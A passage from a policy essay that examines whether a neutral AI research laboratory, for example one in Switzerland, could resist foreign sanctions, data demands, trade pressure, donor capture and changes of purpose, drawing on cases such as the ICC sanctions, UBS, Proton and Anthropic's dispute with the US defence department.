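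By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that most bank cards no longer worked for him, even in Europe, because the card networks are American.

The International Criminal Court already has much of the legal protection that a neutral laboratory would want. It has a founding treaty, about 125 member states, and immunities under its agreement with the Netherlands. None of this obliges an American company to serve its staff. Being based in Geneva would not have helped, because US sanctions bind American suppliers wherever the customer lives. Dutch and German firms are as free as Swiss ones to serve people whom only the United States has sanctioned, as the Swiss firm Proton did. A bank in any of these countries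 may still refuse such customers if it needs access to dollars.

An AI laboratory would suffer more than the court did. Judges can work on paper for a while, but a laboratory that trains its models on rented American servers would have to stop training as soon as it lost access to them.

### American orders for data abroad

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, lets American authorities obtain data from American providers even when the servers are in another country. If a laboratory in Davos kept its files with Amazon or Microsoft in Zurich, an American court could order the provider to hand them over. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

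Critics sometimes overstate this power. It is for criminal investigations, and prosecutors need a judge's warrant to read the contents of an account. It also gives a government information more than control. But the process can take only weeks, and a court may forbid the provider to tell the customer, so a laboratory might never learn that the government had obtained its secrets.

Swiss law offers some protection against foreign demands for data. Article 271 of the criminal code forbids anyone to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, so a provider's staff in Zurich could risk prosecution if they retrieved files for a foreign government. But their colleagues in Seattle could often retrieve the same files remotely. The article protects Swiss sovereignty and doesn't depend on neutrality, so it would work just as well if Switzerland joined NATO.

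### Bank secrecy and pressure on the host

A foreign government can also press the host country instead of the laboratory. Switzerland's retreat on bank secrecy is the best-known example. A 1934 law made it a crime for bank employees to reveal their clients' affairs, and generations of Swiss politicians defended it. In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at UBS, began telling American investigators how the bank helped rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities. In July 2008 an American court allowed the tax authorities to demand the clients' names.

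UBS was weak from the financial crisis, and an American indictment might have destroyed it. In February 2009 it agreed to pay $780 million, and the Swiss financial regulator used emergency powers to give the Americans the names of about 250 clients before Swiss courts had decided the clients' appeals. That August the Swiss government promised to process about 4,450 more accounts. When a Swiss court found the legal basis inadequate the following January, the government turned the agreement into a treaty, which parliament approved.

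Wegelin, then the oldest bank in Switzerland, had no offices in the United States and thought this would protect it. But it kept dollars in an account at another bank there, and American authorities seized more than $16 million from that account. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed. A laboratory with no American office could be just as vulnerable through a single American supplier.

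The United States had a good case against Swiss banking secrecy, which helped people evade tax. A laboratory that refused to hand over a dangerous model would get much more sympathy, in Switzerland and abroad. But banking was one of the country's largest industries, and the state set aside its own rules within eight months to save one bank. Few governments would risk as much for a research institute in Davos.

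### Tariffs on Switzerland

In April 2025 Trump announced a 31 percent tariff on Swiss goods, and in August he imposed one of 39 percent, when the rate for the European Union was 15 percent. He cited the American trade deficit. Switzerland got its rate down to 15 percent that November, partly by promising that Swiss companies would invest $200 billion in the United States. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them, and Trump replaced them with a temporary tariff on most countries under another law.

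None of this concerned AI directly. But Switzerland hired the firm Akin Gump to lobby in Washington for better access to chips, and the contract also covered lobbying against the 31 percent tariff, according to Swissinfo. If an American president objected to a neutral laboratory, Swiss ministers would likewise have to weigh the laboratory against exports of watches and machinery.

China has used trade like this against Norway. In 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government has no say in its decisions. China still suspended trade talks and political contacts with Norway for six years. They resumed in December 2016, when the Norwegian government declared that it would not support actions that undermined China's core interests. The committee kept its independence, but the dispute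 harmed the rest of the country. A neutral laboratory that criticised Chinese AI could put Switzerland in the same position.

Trade pressure takes months or years and is a blunt way to influence one laboratory. Switzerland's neutrality did not soften the American tariffs, and its small size may have made them worse, since it negotiated alone while the EU negotiated for 27 countries.

### Orders from the host state

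The host country can also put pressure on a laboratory for its own reasons. In January 2025 the Swiss government proposed surveillance rules that would have required many online services to identify their users, and larger ones to keep certain communications records for six months. Proton, which sells privacy services, said it would rather leave the country than comply. That summer it launched an AI assistant, Lumo, and kept the servers outside Switzerland because of the legal uncertainty. It planned to invest more than €100 million in the EU, and named Germany and Norway as locations for its equipment.

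Proton had long advertised its Swiss location, but it came to see a Swiss ordinance as a greater danger than hosting in Germany or Norway, which both belong to NATO. The ordinance was only a draft, and parties and businesses strongly opposed it, so Proton was reacting to a risk and perhaps also seeking publicity.

Foreign governments can also work through the host's courts and police. In 2021, after a request from the French police, the Swiss authorities ordered Proton to record a French climate activist's internet address, and it did. A laboratory would also have to obey such an order quickly.

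Swiss export law is also becoming less distinctive. In April 2025 the government added controls on new technologies with both civilian and military uses to match those of its main trading partners, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025). It did so because the international bodies that used to agree lists of controlled technologies were deadlocked. If those partners restrict a kind of AI technology, the Swiss government may also forbid a Swiss laboratory to send it to Beijing.

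### Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department

A laboratory in the United States faces even more direct pressure. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is not neutral. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024.

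The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said he would otherwise label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the restrictions.

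Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no business working with the armed forces could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. A formal designation followed in early March. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if these measures took full effect.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal, because the department used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the first law allowed. She also noted that Anthropic had no technical means of altering a model once the department had installed it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington,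 D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The department can therefore remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

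The department's concern was reasonable, because an army that relies on a private company's software does not want the company to decide in the middle of a war what the software may do. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for a think tank close to Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But as Anthropic's lawyer replied, this is a reason to buy from someone else. The original order went much further and tried to cut the company off from every military contractor.

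### What a Swiss seat would have changed

If Anthropic had been a Swiss foundation with no American office, Hegseth could not have used the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply a model, because the act applies only to companies within reach of American law. Trump's threat of "major civil and criminal consequences" would also have carried much less weight. A laboratory that did no military work would have had no defence contract to lose.

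The ban on dealing with military contractors would have hurt a Swiss laboratory just as much. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and both sell to the American armed forces. If they had obeyed Hegseth's announcement as written, they would have had to stop supplying Anthropic, and a laboratory in Davos under the same ban would have lost their servers too. Even the narrower designation now in force can affect customers abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises firms that work for the American government, inside or outside the United States, to check where they use Anthropic's models.

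A Swiss laboratory would also have had weaker rights in an American court. Anthropic won in California largely on constitutional grounds, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no right to free speech under the American constitution. Judge Lin suggested that Congress had left the usual hearings out of the first law because most hostile adversaries are foreigners with no right to them. Anthropic described the second law as "aimed at hostile foreign actors" in its request for a rehearing, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A foreign laboratory could still argue that officials had exceeded the law, but it would be a more natural target for these laws than a company from San Francisco.

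### The value of distance from a great power

Being outside a great power's direct legal reach still gives a laboratory substantial protection, because a foreign government has to act through a supplier, a bank or the host state, and any of these may refuse or delay. The Netherlands did not close the International Criminal Court, and the court is replacing Microsoft's software with European software. As with IIASA, a neutral host also need not worry that defying Washington will weaken an alliance it relies on for defence.

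Pressure from abroad is also often easier to see than pressure at home. Governments publish tariffs, export rules and sanctions lists, so anyone can see whether a laboratory resists or gives way. At home, an official can privately press a company that wants government contracts. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, but outsiders can't tell which of those suppliers had concerns and kept quiet.

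Foreign pressure can also be hidden. An order to hand over data may require the laboratory to keep the order secret, and diplomats can threaten a trade dispute in private. Months after Khan lost his email, the public still could not tell who had disconnected him. A laboratory could help by promising to publish every foreign demand that the law allowed it to disclose.

### Protection against each kind of pressure

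A laboratory that wanted to refuse a powerful state's demands would have to prepare for each kind of pressure separately.

| Means of pressure | Best protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | A stockpile, and chips from several makers | Chips age, and most of the makers are American |
| Loss of cloud services and software | Its own servers and open-source programs | It still needs spare parts and technical support |
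| Sanctions on individuals | Deputies who can sign and pay, and non-American banks and email | The people under sanctions still suffer |
| American orders for data | Its own servers, or encryption keys that only it holds | Partners may keep copies with American providers |
| Trade pressure on the host | Sites in several countries | A great power can press several hosts at once |
| The host's own orders | Treaty immunities | The host has to agree to them |

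Treaty immunities, the protection that supporters of a CERN for AI value most, are the least effective against American pressure. They would have spared a laboratory the trouble that Proton feared, but they cannot force Nvidia to supply it with chips.

Having several sites would help most if they were in countries with different foreign ties, such as Switzerland, Brazil and Singapore. If Switzerland gave in to pressure from a tariff, the work could continue elsewhere. But each site would be subject to its host country's police and courts, and each one that held a copy of a powerful model would give thieves and spies another place to steal it. A laboratory that published its models would not face this risk of theft.

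A laboratory that only tested and studied models could stockpile chips while the rules allowed it, much as the criminal court paid salaries in advance, and then work for years without asking anyone's permission. But a laboratory that built frontier models would have to buy new chips every few years, and the American government could refuse each order.

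## Funding and the risk of capture by companies and donors

The third premise is that a laboratory in a neutral country can refuse the demands of companies and donors as well as those of states. The standard theory of how companies come to control institutions meant to serve the public is about government regulators, and much of it goes back to a 1971 article.

### Stigler on regulators

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, rather than to protect the public. A government can coerce people, which no company can do, and companies want to use this power to keep out rivals. Stigler noted that the American aviation regulator had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938.

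His most detailed example was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. He found stricter limits in states where railways carried freight over short distances and so were most exposed to competition from trucks, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and the roads were good. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations could carry only 7,000 pounds, half as much as one that served a single station and did not compete with the trains.

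Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though people now associate it with him.

### A stricter definition of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that Stigler's followers find capture too easily. Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. A company may profit from a rule by accident, or because the rule is good for everyone. Carpenter and Moss therefore speak of capture only when an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture has to show three things:

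- what the public interest is, stated precisely enough that others could prove the claim wrong;
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- that the industry wanted this and did something that plausibly caused a good part of it.

They also think capture comes in degrees. When it is weak, the public loses some of the benefit of regulation but is still better off than without it. When it is strong, the public would do better if the government abolished the regulation or started again.

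The first requirement is easier to meet for a laboratory than for a regulator, because a laboratory's charter states its purpose. A critic could test the second by comparing the laboratory's projects before and after a large gift. The third is the hardest to prove, and it may be too strict. Suppose a cloud company pays a large part of a laboratory's costs, and the researchers stop studying competition between cloud companies because they don't want trouble. The company has asked for nothing, so Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture. But the public loses the same research as it would if the company had told them to stop. For a laboratory, it makes more sense to count this as capture too, even if the donor didn't intend it. The donor's intent still matters when choosing a remedy, since a rule against interference by donors would not stop researchers from censoring themselves.

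Influence is much broader than capture and often useful. A company's engineers influence a laboratory for the better if they find a mistake in its safety test and persuade the researchers to correct it. Reiss (2014) similarly defends close relations between regulators and industry because they can give an agency better information and make companies more willing to comply. A laboratory that tests AI models can hardly avoid talking to the companies that make them.

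Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology seems to have depended on one main funder without being captured by it. It raised more than $100 million up to 2025, mostly from Open Philanthropy. Scott Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, calls this concentration a weakness but describes the centre as productive, and he reports no attempt by the funder to redirect its work.

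### Neutrality and companies

Neutrality between states does not protect a laboratory from capture by companies or donors. It could give Chinese and American officials the same access to its work and still depend on one company for all its rented servers.

A policy of neutrality might make a laboratory more dependent on companies. If it refused money from the American and Chinese governments to avoid favouring either, it would need other funders, and the richest private donors with an interest in AI are technology companies and people who made fortunes from them. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, so the laboratory might still end up tied to one of the two countries.

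### How a company can gain a hold

Grants are the most obvious way for companies and donors to influence a laboratory. The Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, which Microsoft helped to start with a gift in 2013, refuses research money that comes with conditions. This is a good rule, but it only covers explicit conditions. A researcher whose grant runs out next year may still wonder what the donor would like to read.

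Donating compute gives a company more leverage over a laboratory than donating cash. If the company has idle chips, lending them costs it much less than the laboratory would have to pay to rent the same capacity. The company can also cut off access in an afternoon. By then the researchers may have written their software for its chips, and moving to another supplier could take months.

Joint posts, in which a researcher works part of the week for a company, can give a laboratory a view of models that outsiders never see. In return, the researcher may need the company's permission to publish.

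Companies can also hire a laboratory's staff. Carpenter and Moss mention a member of the American telecommunications regulator who took a senior job with a regulated company little more than a year after helping to decide several cases in the industry's favour. They treat this as a reason for suspicion, not proof. Researchers who test a company's models may hope to work there. A laboratory could forbid its researchers to join a company whose models they have tested for two years after leaving, but some good applicants would then want more money or go straight to the company.

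Funders' influence is hardest to detect when it works through the choice of research questions, because every published result may be correct. From 1954, American tobacco companies funded a good deal of genuine medical research, much of which had little to do with whether smoking causes cancer. An AI company might similarly fund a laboratory's research on protecting models from hackers and leave others to fund research on whether the company had become too powerful.

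### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on how funding affects research comes from drug trials, which are similar enough to compare and usually have publicly declared funders. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely than others to report favourable results and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

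The company-funded trials were about as sound as the others on most standard measures, and better at concealing from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment, so careless methods did not explain the difference. The bias more likely came from decisions made before or after the trial, such as which rival drug to test against, at what dose, and whether to publish. A laboratory could therefore follow every rule of good method and still produce research that suited its donor.

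*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives more recent figures for 409 prominent trials with some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by companies and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Favourable results were also more common, by about the same margin, in trials with at least one author from industry than in trials with none, which is relevant to joint posts. Neither comparison proves that companies distorted the results. Companies tend to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, and other scientists may cite successful trials more often.

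*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of additives in infant formula, however, found no significant link between the funder and the conclusion. Of the 40 trials funded by industry, 32 (80 percent) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 (64 percent) that declared other funding. With only 11 trials in the second group, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the review could just as easily have missed a real effect.

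These findings apply best to a laboratory that tests AI models, because a safety test, like a drug trial, involves a product, a manufacturer who hopes it will pass, and a published result. They apply less clearly to the fundamental research that Fischer and Wenger wanted. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about how funding affects basic science.

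### Technology companies and AI researchers

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They argue that both used academic funding to look socially responsible, influence universities and their events, steer the questions scientists ask, and find academics who would speak up for them. They also traced the funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI faculty whose funding sources they could identify had taken money from large technology companies.

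This shows how many researchers are exposed to the companies' influence, but not how it affects their work. The Cochrane review compared the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, but Abdalla and Abdalla did not. Technology companies also have more innocent reasons than tobacco companies to pay for research, since they use much of it and want to hire the graduates. Still, if most leading AI researchers have taken such money, a new laboratory would struggle to find senior staff who had not, or independent experts to review its work.

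### Why high costs create patrons

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of this is for data centres. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April that the company was investing about $200 billion, according to Nusca's *Who's speaking at Fortune Brainstorm Tech 2026* (2026). By July the plan had grown to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). Alphabet raised its plan too, so the total for the four companies is probably higher now.

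Together, the four companies spend $725 billion a year, or almost $2 billion a day. In a little over an hour they spend $100 million, which would be a generous annual budget for a research institute. In a week they spend about as much as the €35 billion European plan would cost in a year.

The more a laboratory costs, the fewer donors can pay for it. Many foundations and rich individuals could afford $12 million a year. A budget of $100 million would take several large donors or a willing government. Only large states, groups of states and a few companies could pay almost €12 billion a year. OpenAI began as a non-profit but turned to investors because donations could not cover the cost of its research. A donor that nobody could replace can influence a laboratory without making threats, because the managers can work out what would happen if it left.

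### How long the money would last

Suppose a laboratory spends 100 million francs a year, gets 40 percent of this from one donor and has reserves of 60 million. If the donor leaves, the reserves will cover the gap of 40 million a year for 18 months, after which the laboratory must find new money or cut its spending by 40 percent. Eighteen months is a short time to replace that income, since IIASA waited almost as long for the American government to decide on a single application. If the largest donor gave only 10 percent, the same reserves would last six years.

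An endowment is a more lasting solution. The laboratory invests a large sum and spends only a small share of it each year, so that the fund keeps its value after inflation. If that share is 4 percent, a laboratory that spends 100 million a year needs an endowment of 2.5 billion (100 million ÷ 0.04). At 5 percent it needs only 2 billion, but the risk that the fund will shrink is greater.

| Institution | Annual budget | Endowment at 4% | Endowment at 5% |
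|---|---|---|---|
| Wallsten's proposed institute | $12 million | $300 million | $240 million |
| The laboratory in the example | 100 million francs | 2.5 billion francs | 2 billion francs |
| The Centre for Future Generations' plan | €11.7 billion | about €290 billion | about €230 billion |

An endowment of €290 billion would be more than five times the size of Harvard's, the largest of any university. No donor is likely to give that much and keep no say in how it is used. The third premise is therefore almost certainly false of a privately funded laboratory that builds frontier models, though it can be true of a small institute that has collected its money in advance.

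### Caps, donor lists and public money

A cap on what any one donor may give is the simplest safeguard. Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns on communications policy, accepts no more than 10 percent of its annual budget from any single corporation. A laboratory that applied this rule to all donors would need at least ten and would spend much more time raising money. If a company offered it 40 million francs towards a budget of 100 million, it would have to refuse 30 million.

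A cap on each donor's share also fails if the donors want the same thing. Public Knowledge's larger supporters in 2024 included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If five AI companies each paid 10 percent of a laboratory's costs, half its money would come from firms that might all dislike the same research. The laboratory would need a second cap on the industry's total share, and it would have to count donated compute at its replacement cost.

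Publishing the names of donors costs almost nothing to administer, but it drives away those who want privacy. Practice varies a good deal:

- Columbia University's Knight Institute takes major gifts only from donors who let it disclose their support, according to the Knight Institute's *Major Supporters*. Under this rule Lab42 would have to name its private backers or do without their larger gifts.
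- Brookings (2026), a large think tank in Washington, refuses anonymity to companies and governments and publishes the rough size of each gift. It listed Amazon and Google's charitable arm at between $500,000 and $1 million each for the second half of 2025. Two donors of larger sums remained anonymous.
- The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, names Alphabet, Amazon and Anthropic among those who gave more than $10,000 in a year, in ITIF's *Our Supporters*. It gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether a company paid for a conference or for half the staff.

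A good list shows readers where to look for bias. It does not make the laboratory less dependent on its funders, and it may reassure people more than it should.

Pooled public money, which several governments pay into a common budget as they do at CERN, could free a laboratory from dependence on companies altogether. It is also the only realistic way to fund a very large laboratory without them. But it would make the laboratory more dependent on governments, which makes the second premise harder to satisfy. Governments also change their minds about what they want from research. Wallsten points out that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million and then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which he takes as a sign of a narrower remit. One government could not easily make such a change alone at a jointly funded laboratory, but the governments would need a long negotiation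 to set up the fund and another whenever one of them left.

### An endowment that donors cannot take back

The institute that Wallsten proposed in March 2026 would have fourteen resident scholars and cost about $12 million a year. An endowment of $250 million would pay for it if the trustees spent 5 percent a year. Wallsten expects the first money to come from two or three leading AI companies and one or two large foundations. Donors could not sit on the board, veto its decisions or take their money back. The trustees' terms would end at different times, so nobody could replace them all at once.

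Wallsten, who proposes that AI companies pay for research on how to govern them, is president of the Technology Policy Institute, which has itself taken money from companies with an interest in the subjects it studies. *Telecoms Gave These Organizations Millions*, written by the left-leaning group Media Matters during a dispute over internet regulation, names AT&T, Charter and Comcast among the institute's supporters and reports that the cable industry's trade association gave it $1 million between 2011 and 2014. Wallsten presents the proposal as his own view, and the institute's funding does not make it wrong, but readers should know about that funding when they assess it.

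The endowment's main drawback is that the institute must raise about twenty years' spending at the start, from donors who then lose all control over it. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that Wallsten takes as a model, shows how hard this is. Its founders hoped for an endowment of $300 million. Forty years later it operates on $9 million to $11 million a year and often runs a deficit. Even $250 million might not be enough for Wallsten's institute. If poor returns forced the trustees to spend only 4 percent of the endowment a year, they would have $10 million, which is $2 million too little. That shortfall is roughly the pay of eight of the ten senior scholars.

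Wallsten would also put the institute well away from Washington or Brussels, where he thinks the scholars would come under pressure to cultivate the people they study. The scholars would then have less contact with officials, so he budgets for one senior person to get research to officials in time for their decisions. But distance from a capital does little to keep companies away. Davos is a long way from Bern, and the heads of the world's largest companies still go there every January for the World Economic Forum.

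Even if donors cannot take back a gift, the institution that received it may hope for another. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board and added $150 million in 2022. But the trust funds the board for only a limited number of years, and Meta is the board's only source of funds, so its members may have to think about the next payment. A permanent endowment avoids this problem as long as the trustees never spend more than it can sustain.

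Wallsten concedes that founders have the most influence at the beginning, and rules against later interference cannot undo the choices they make then. A company that helped choose the first trustees and write the research agenda may never need a veto. A neutral laboratory that wanted money from AI companies could reduce this danger by having foundations and universities choose the trustees and set the agenda before any company paid.

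## Ownership and charters that hold a laboratory to its purpose

An endowment can free a laboratory from dependence on donors, but it does not stop the board from spending the money on other purposes. Several leading AI developers began with a promise to benefit humanity, and their histories are the best evidence of which rules make such a promise last.

### Five tests of an entrenched purpose

An entrenched purpose has the same protection as CERN's ban on military work, which nobody who runs or funds the laboratory can change alone. A founder who writes "for the benefit of humanity" into a charter has achieved little if next year's board can delete the words by a simple majority. The board could also leave the words alone and sell the laboratory to a company that ignores them. Five questions cover the main ways around a charter:

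- **Who can change the purpose?** The safest answer is somebody outside the institution who gains nothing from the change.
- **Who appoints the board?** Directors decide what a vague purpose means in practice, so whoever chooses them may be able to change the purpose without touching the text.
- **Who can sell the assets?** Models, chips and patents can pass to a buyer who never accepted the purpose.
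- **Who can dissolve the institution?** Owners who cannot change its purpose may close it and start another.
- **Who can take it to court?** If nobody can enforce a rule, it lasts only as long as the people it binds want to keep it.

### Swiss foundations

Lab42 belongs to a Swiss foundation, and a new neutral laboratory in Switzerland might well take the same form. Mueller (2026) explains in *Law & Compliance* that a founder creates a foundation by setting aside assets for a particular purpose, in a public deed or a will. A foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it.

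The board cannot change the purpose by itself. It has to ask the public authorities, though the authority that supervises the foundation can also start the process. The *Swiss Civil Code of 10 December 1907* (droit-bilingue.ch) allows a change only if the purpose's significance or effect has changed so much that the foundation plainly no longer matches the founder's intentions. A foundation created to light a town with gas lamps would probably meet this test today, but one whose board had merely found a more profitable line of work would not.

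The founder has an easier route. If the deed reserves the right, the authority must change the purpose at the founder's request once ten years have passed. Since 2024 the founder can reserve the same right over the foundation's organisation, according to swissrights.ch's *SCC Art. 86a*. A charitable purpose can be replaced only by another charitable one, but the two can differ widely. A laboratory that studies the dangers of AI and one that writes tutoring software for schools could both be charitable.

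The board also cannot close the foundation by vote alone. According to Global Law Experts, the supervisory authority must first confirm that there is a legal ground, such as that the foundation has achieved its purpose or can no longer achieve it. Since 2024, founders, donors, beneficiaries, creditors and board members with an interest in the matter have been able to complain to the authority about the board's conduct, and they can appeal to a court if the authority rejects the complaint. An ordinary member of the public probably could not show such an interest in a foundation meant to benefit everyone.

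A federal office in Bern supervises Swiss foundations that work internationally. This legal form protects a laboratory well against its donors, and against its founder if the deed is strict, but it gives the host state the decisive role. The office cannot legally change a foundation's purpose because a foreign government has complained, and a court could overturn such a change. But parliament can change the law, and the Swiss government used emergency powers under American pressure in the UBS case.

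Lab42 guards against a change of purpose better than it meets the other tests. Its founder, acting alone, can legally bind the foundation, and its discoveries could pass into a business through the patents and company stakes it may hold. Mindfire's description of the group does not name the owners of Mindfire AG, the sister company, so outsiders cannot tell from it who would profit if the research moved there.

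### University institutes and treaty organisations

An institute at a public university has almost no protection of its own. It usually has no legal personality, so the university owns its equipment, appoints its director and can merge, rename or close it, as Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute. At ETH Zurich, the government appoints the board that oversees the university. The Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of research, which helps a professor who publishes an unwelcome finding, but it does not oblige the university to keep her institute open.

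A treaty organisation such as CERN is much harder to redirect, because all its members must accept an amendment. Its main weakness is that few can take it to court. Only member states can bring a dispute over the treaty before an international court, and the organisation's immunities keep almost everyone else's complaints out of national courts.

### Companies owned by a foundation

A laboratory that needs customers or investors could be a company controlled by a foundation. Proton, the Geneva email company, adopted this structure in 2024, ten years after its launch. Its co-founders Andy Yen and Jason Stockman and its first employee, Dingchao Lu, gave shares to a new non-profit, the Proton Foundation, which became the primary shareholder, according to Startupticker's *Proton founders establish foundation as primary shareholder*. The company still sells its services for profit. The foundation's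 trustees have a legal duty to follow its purpose, which is to defend Proton's original mission, according to an extract from the company's announcement quoted in gkaklas's *TLDR Proton Foundation*.

How much the foundation can do depends on its share of the votes. heise online's *Proton* calls it the majority shareholder, but Proton itself called it only the "primary" shareholder. Swiss company law requires two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting to change a company's purpose. With 40 percent of the votes, for example, the foundation could stop the other shareholders from turning Proton into an advertising business, but they could still elect directors who neglected privacy. With more than half, it could choose the directors itself. Proton says nobody can take control of the company without the foundation's consent, which would prevent a hostile takeover in either case.

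The Proton Foundation isn't entirely separate from the company, because its five listed trustees include Yen and Lu. The other three include Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. If the company's managers wanted something that its purpose forbade, they would need to win over only one outsider.

None of this depends on Swiss neutrality. Denmark, a NATO member, has some of the oldest foundation-owned companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Proton has threatened to leave Switzerland, but its foundation in Geneva could still control the company and hold it to its purpose if the servers were in Norway or Germany.

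### Public benefit corporations

Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, lets a company register as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and a specific public benefit named in its founding certificate. The duty is weak because directors who have considered all three can usually choose profit without breaking the law. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it, so the people it was supposed to benefit cannot.

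OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and each also gives a separate body, a foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic, power over its board. The table compares the usual rules for each legal form, though a particular charter may be stricter.

| Legal form | Who can change the purpose | Who appoints the board | Who can sell the assets | Who can dissolve it | Who can take it to court |
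|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss foundation | The authorities, on narrow grounds | Whoever the deed names, often the board itself | The board, within the purpose | The authorities, on legal grounds | People with an interest, after complaining to the supervisor |
| Public university institute | The university | The university | The university | The university | Hardly anyone, over its purpose |
| Treaty organisation | The member states, unanimously at CERN | The member states | The governing council | The member states | Member states |
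| Company owned by a foundation | Two-thirds of shareholders' votes, in Switzerland | Shareholders, so the foundation if it has a majority | The company's board | Two-thirds of shareholders' votes, in Switzerland | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation with a trust | The board and shareholders | The trust for some or most seats, shareholders for the rest | The board, with a shareholder vote on selling the whole | The board and shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough holding |

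### OpenAI's nonprofit and the crisis of 2023

OpenAI has been through more legal forms than any other leading AI developer. It began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free from any need to make money for investors. In 2018 it published a charter that put its duty to humanity first, though it had written the charter itself and could rewrite it. The charter committed OpenAI to spread the benefits of AI widely and avoid concentrating power. Unusually, it also promised that if another careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help.

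In 2019 OpenAI needed investors' money, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times the investment for the first round. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

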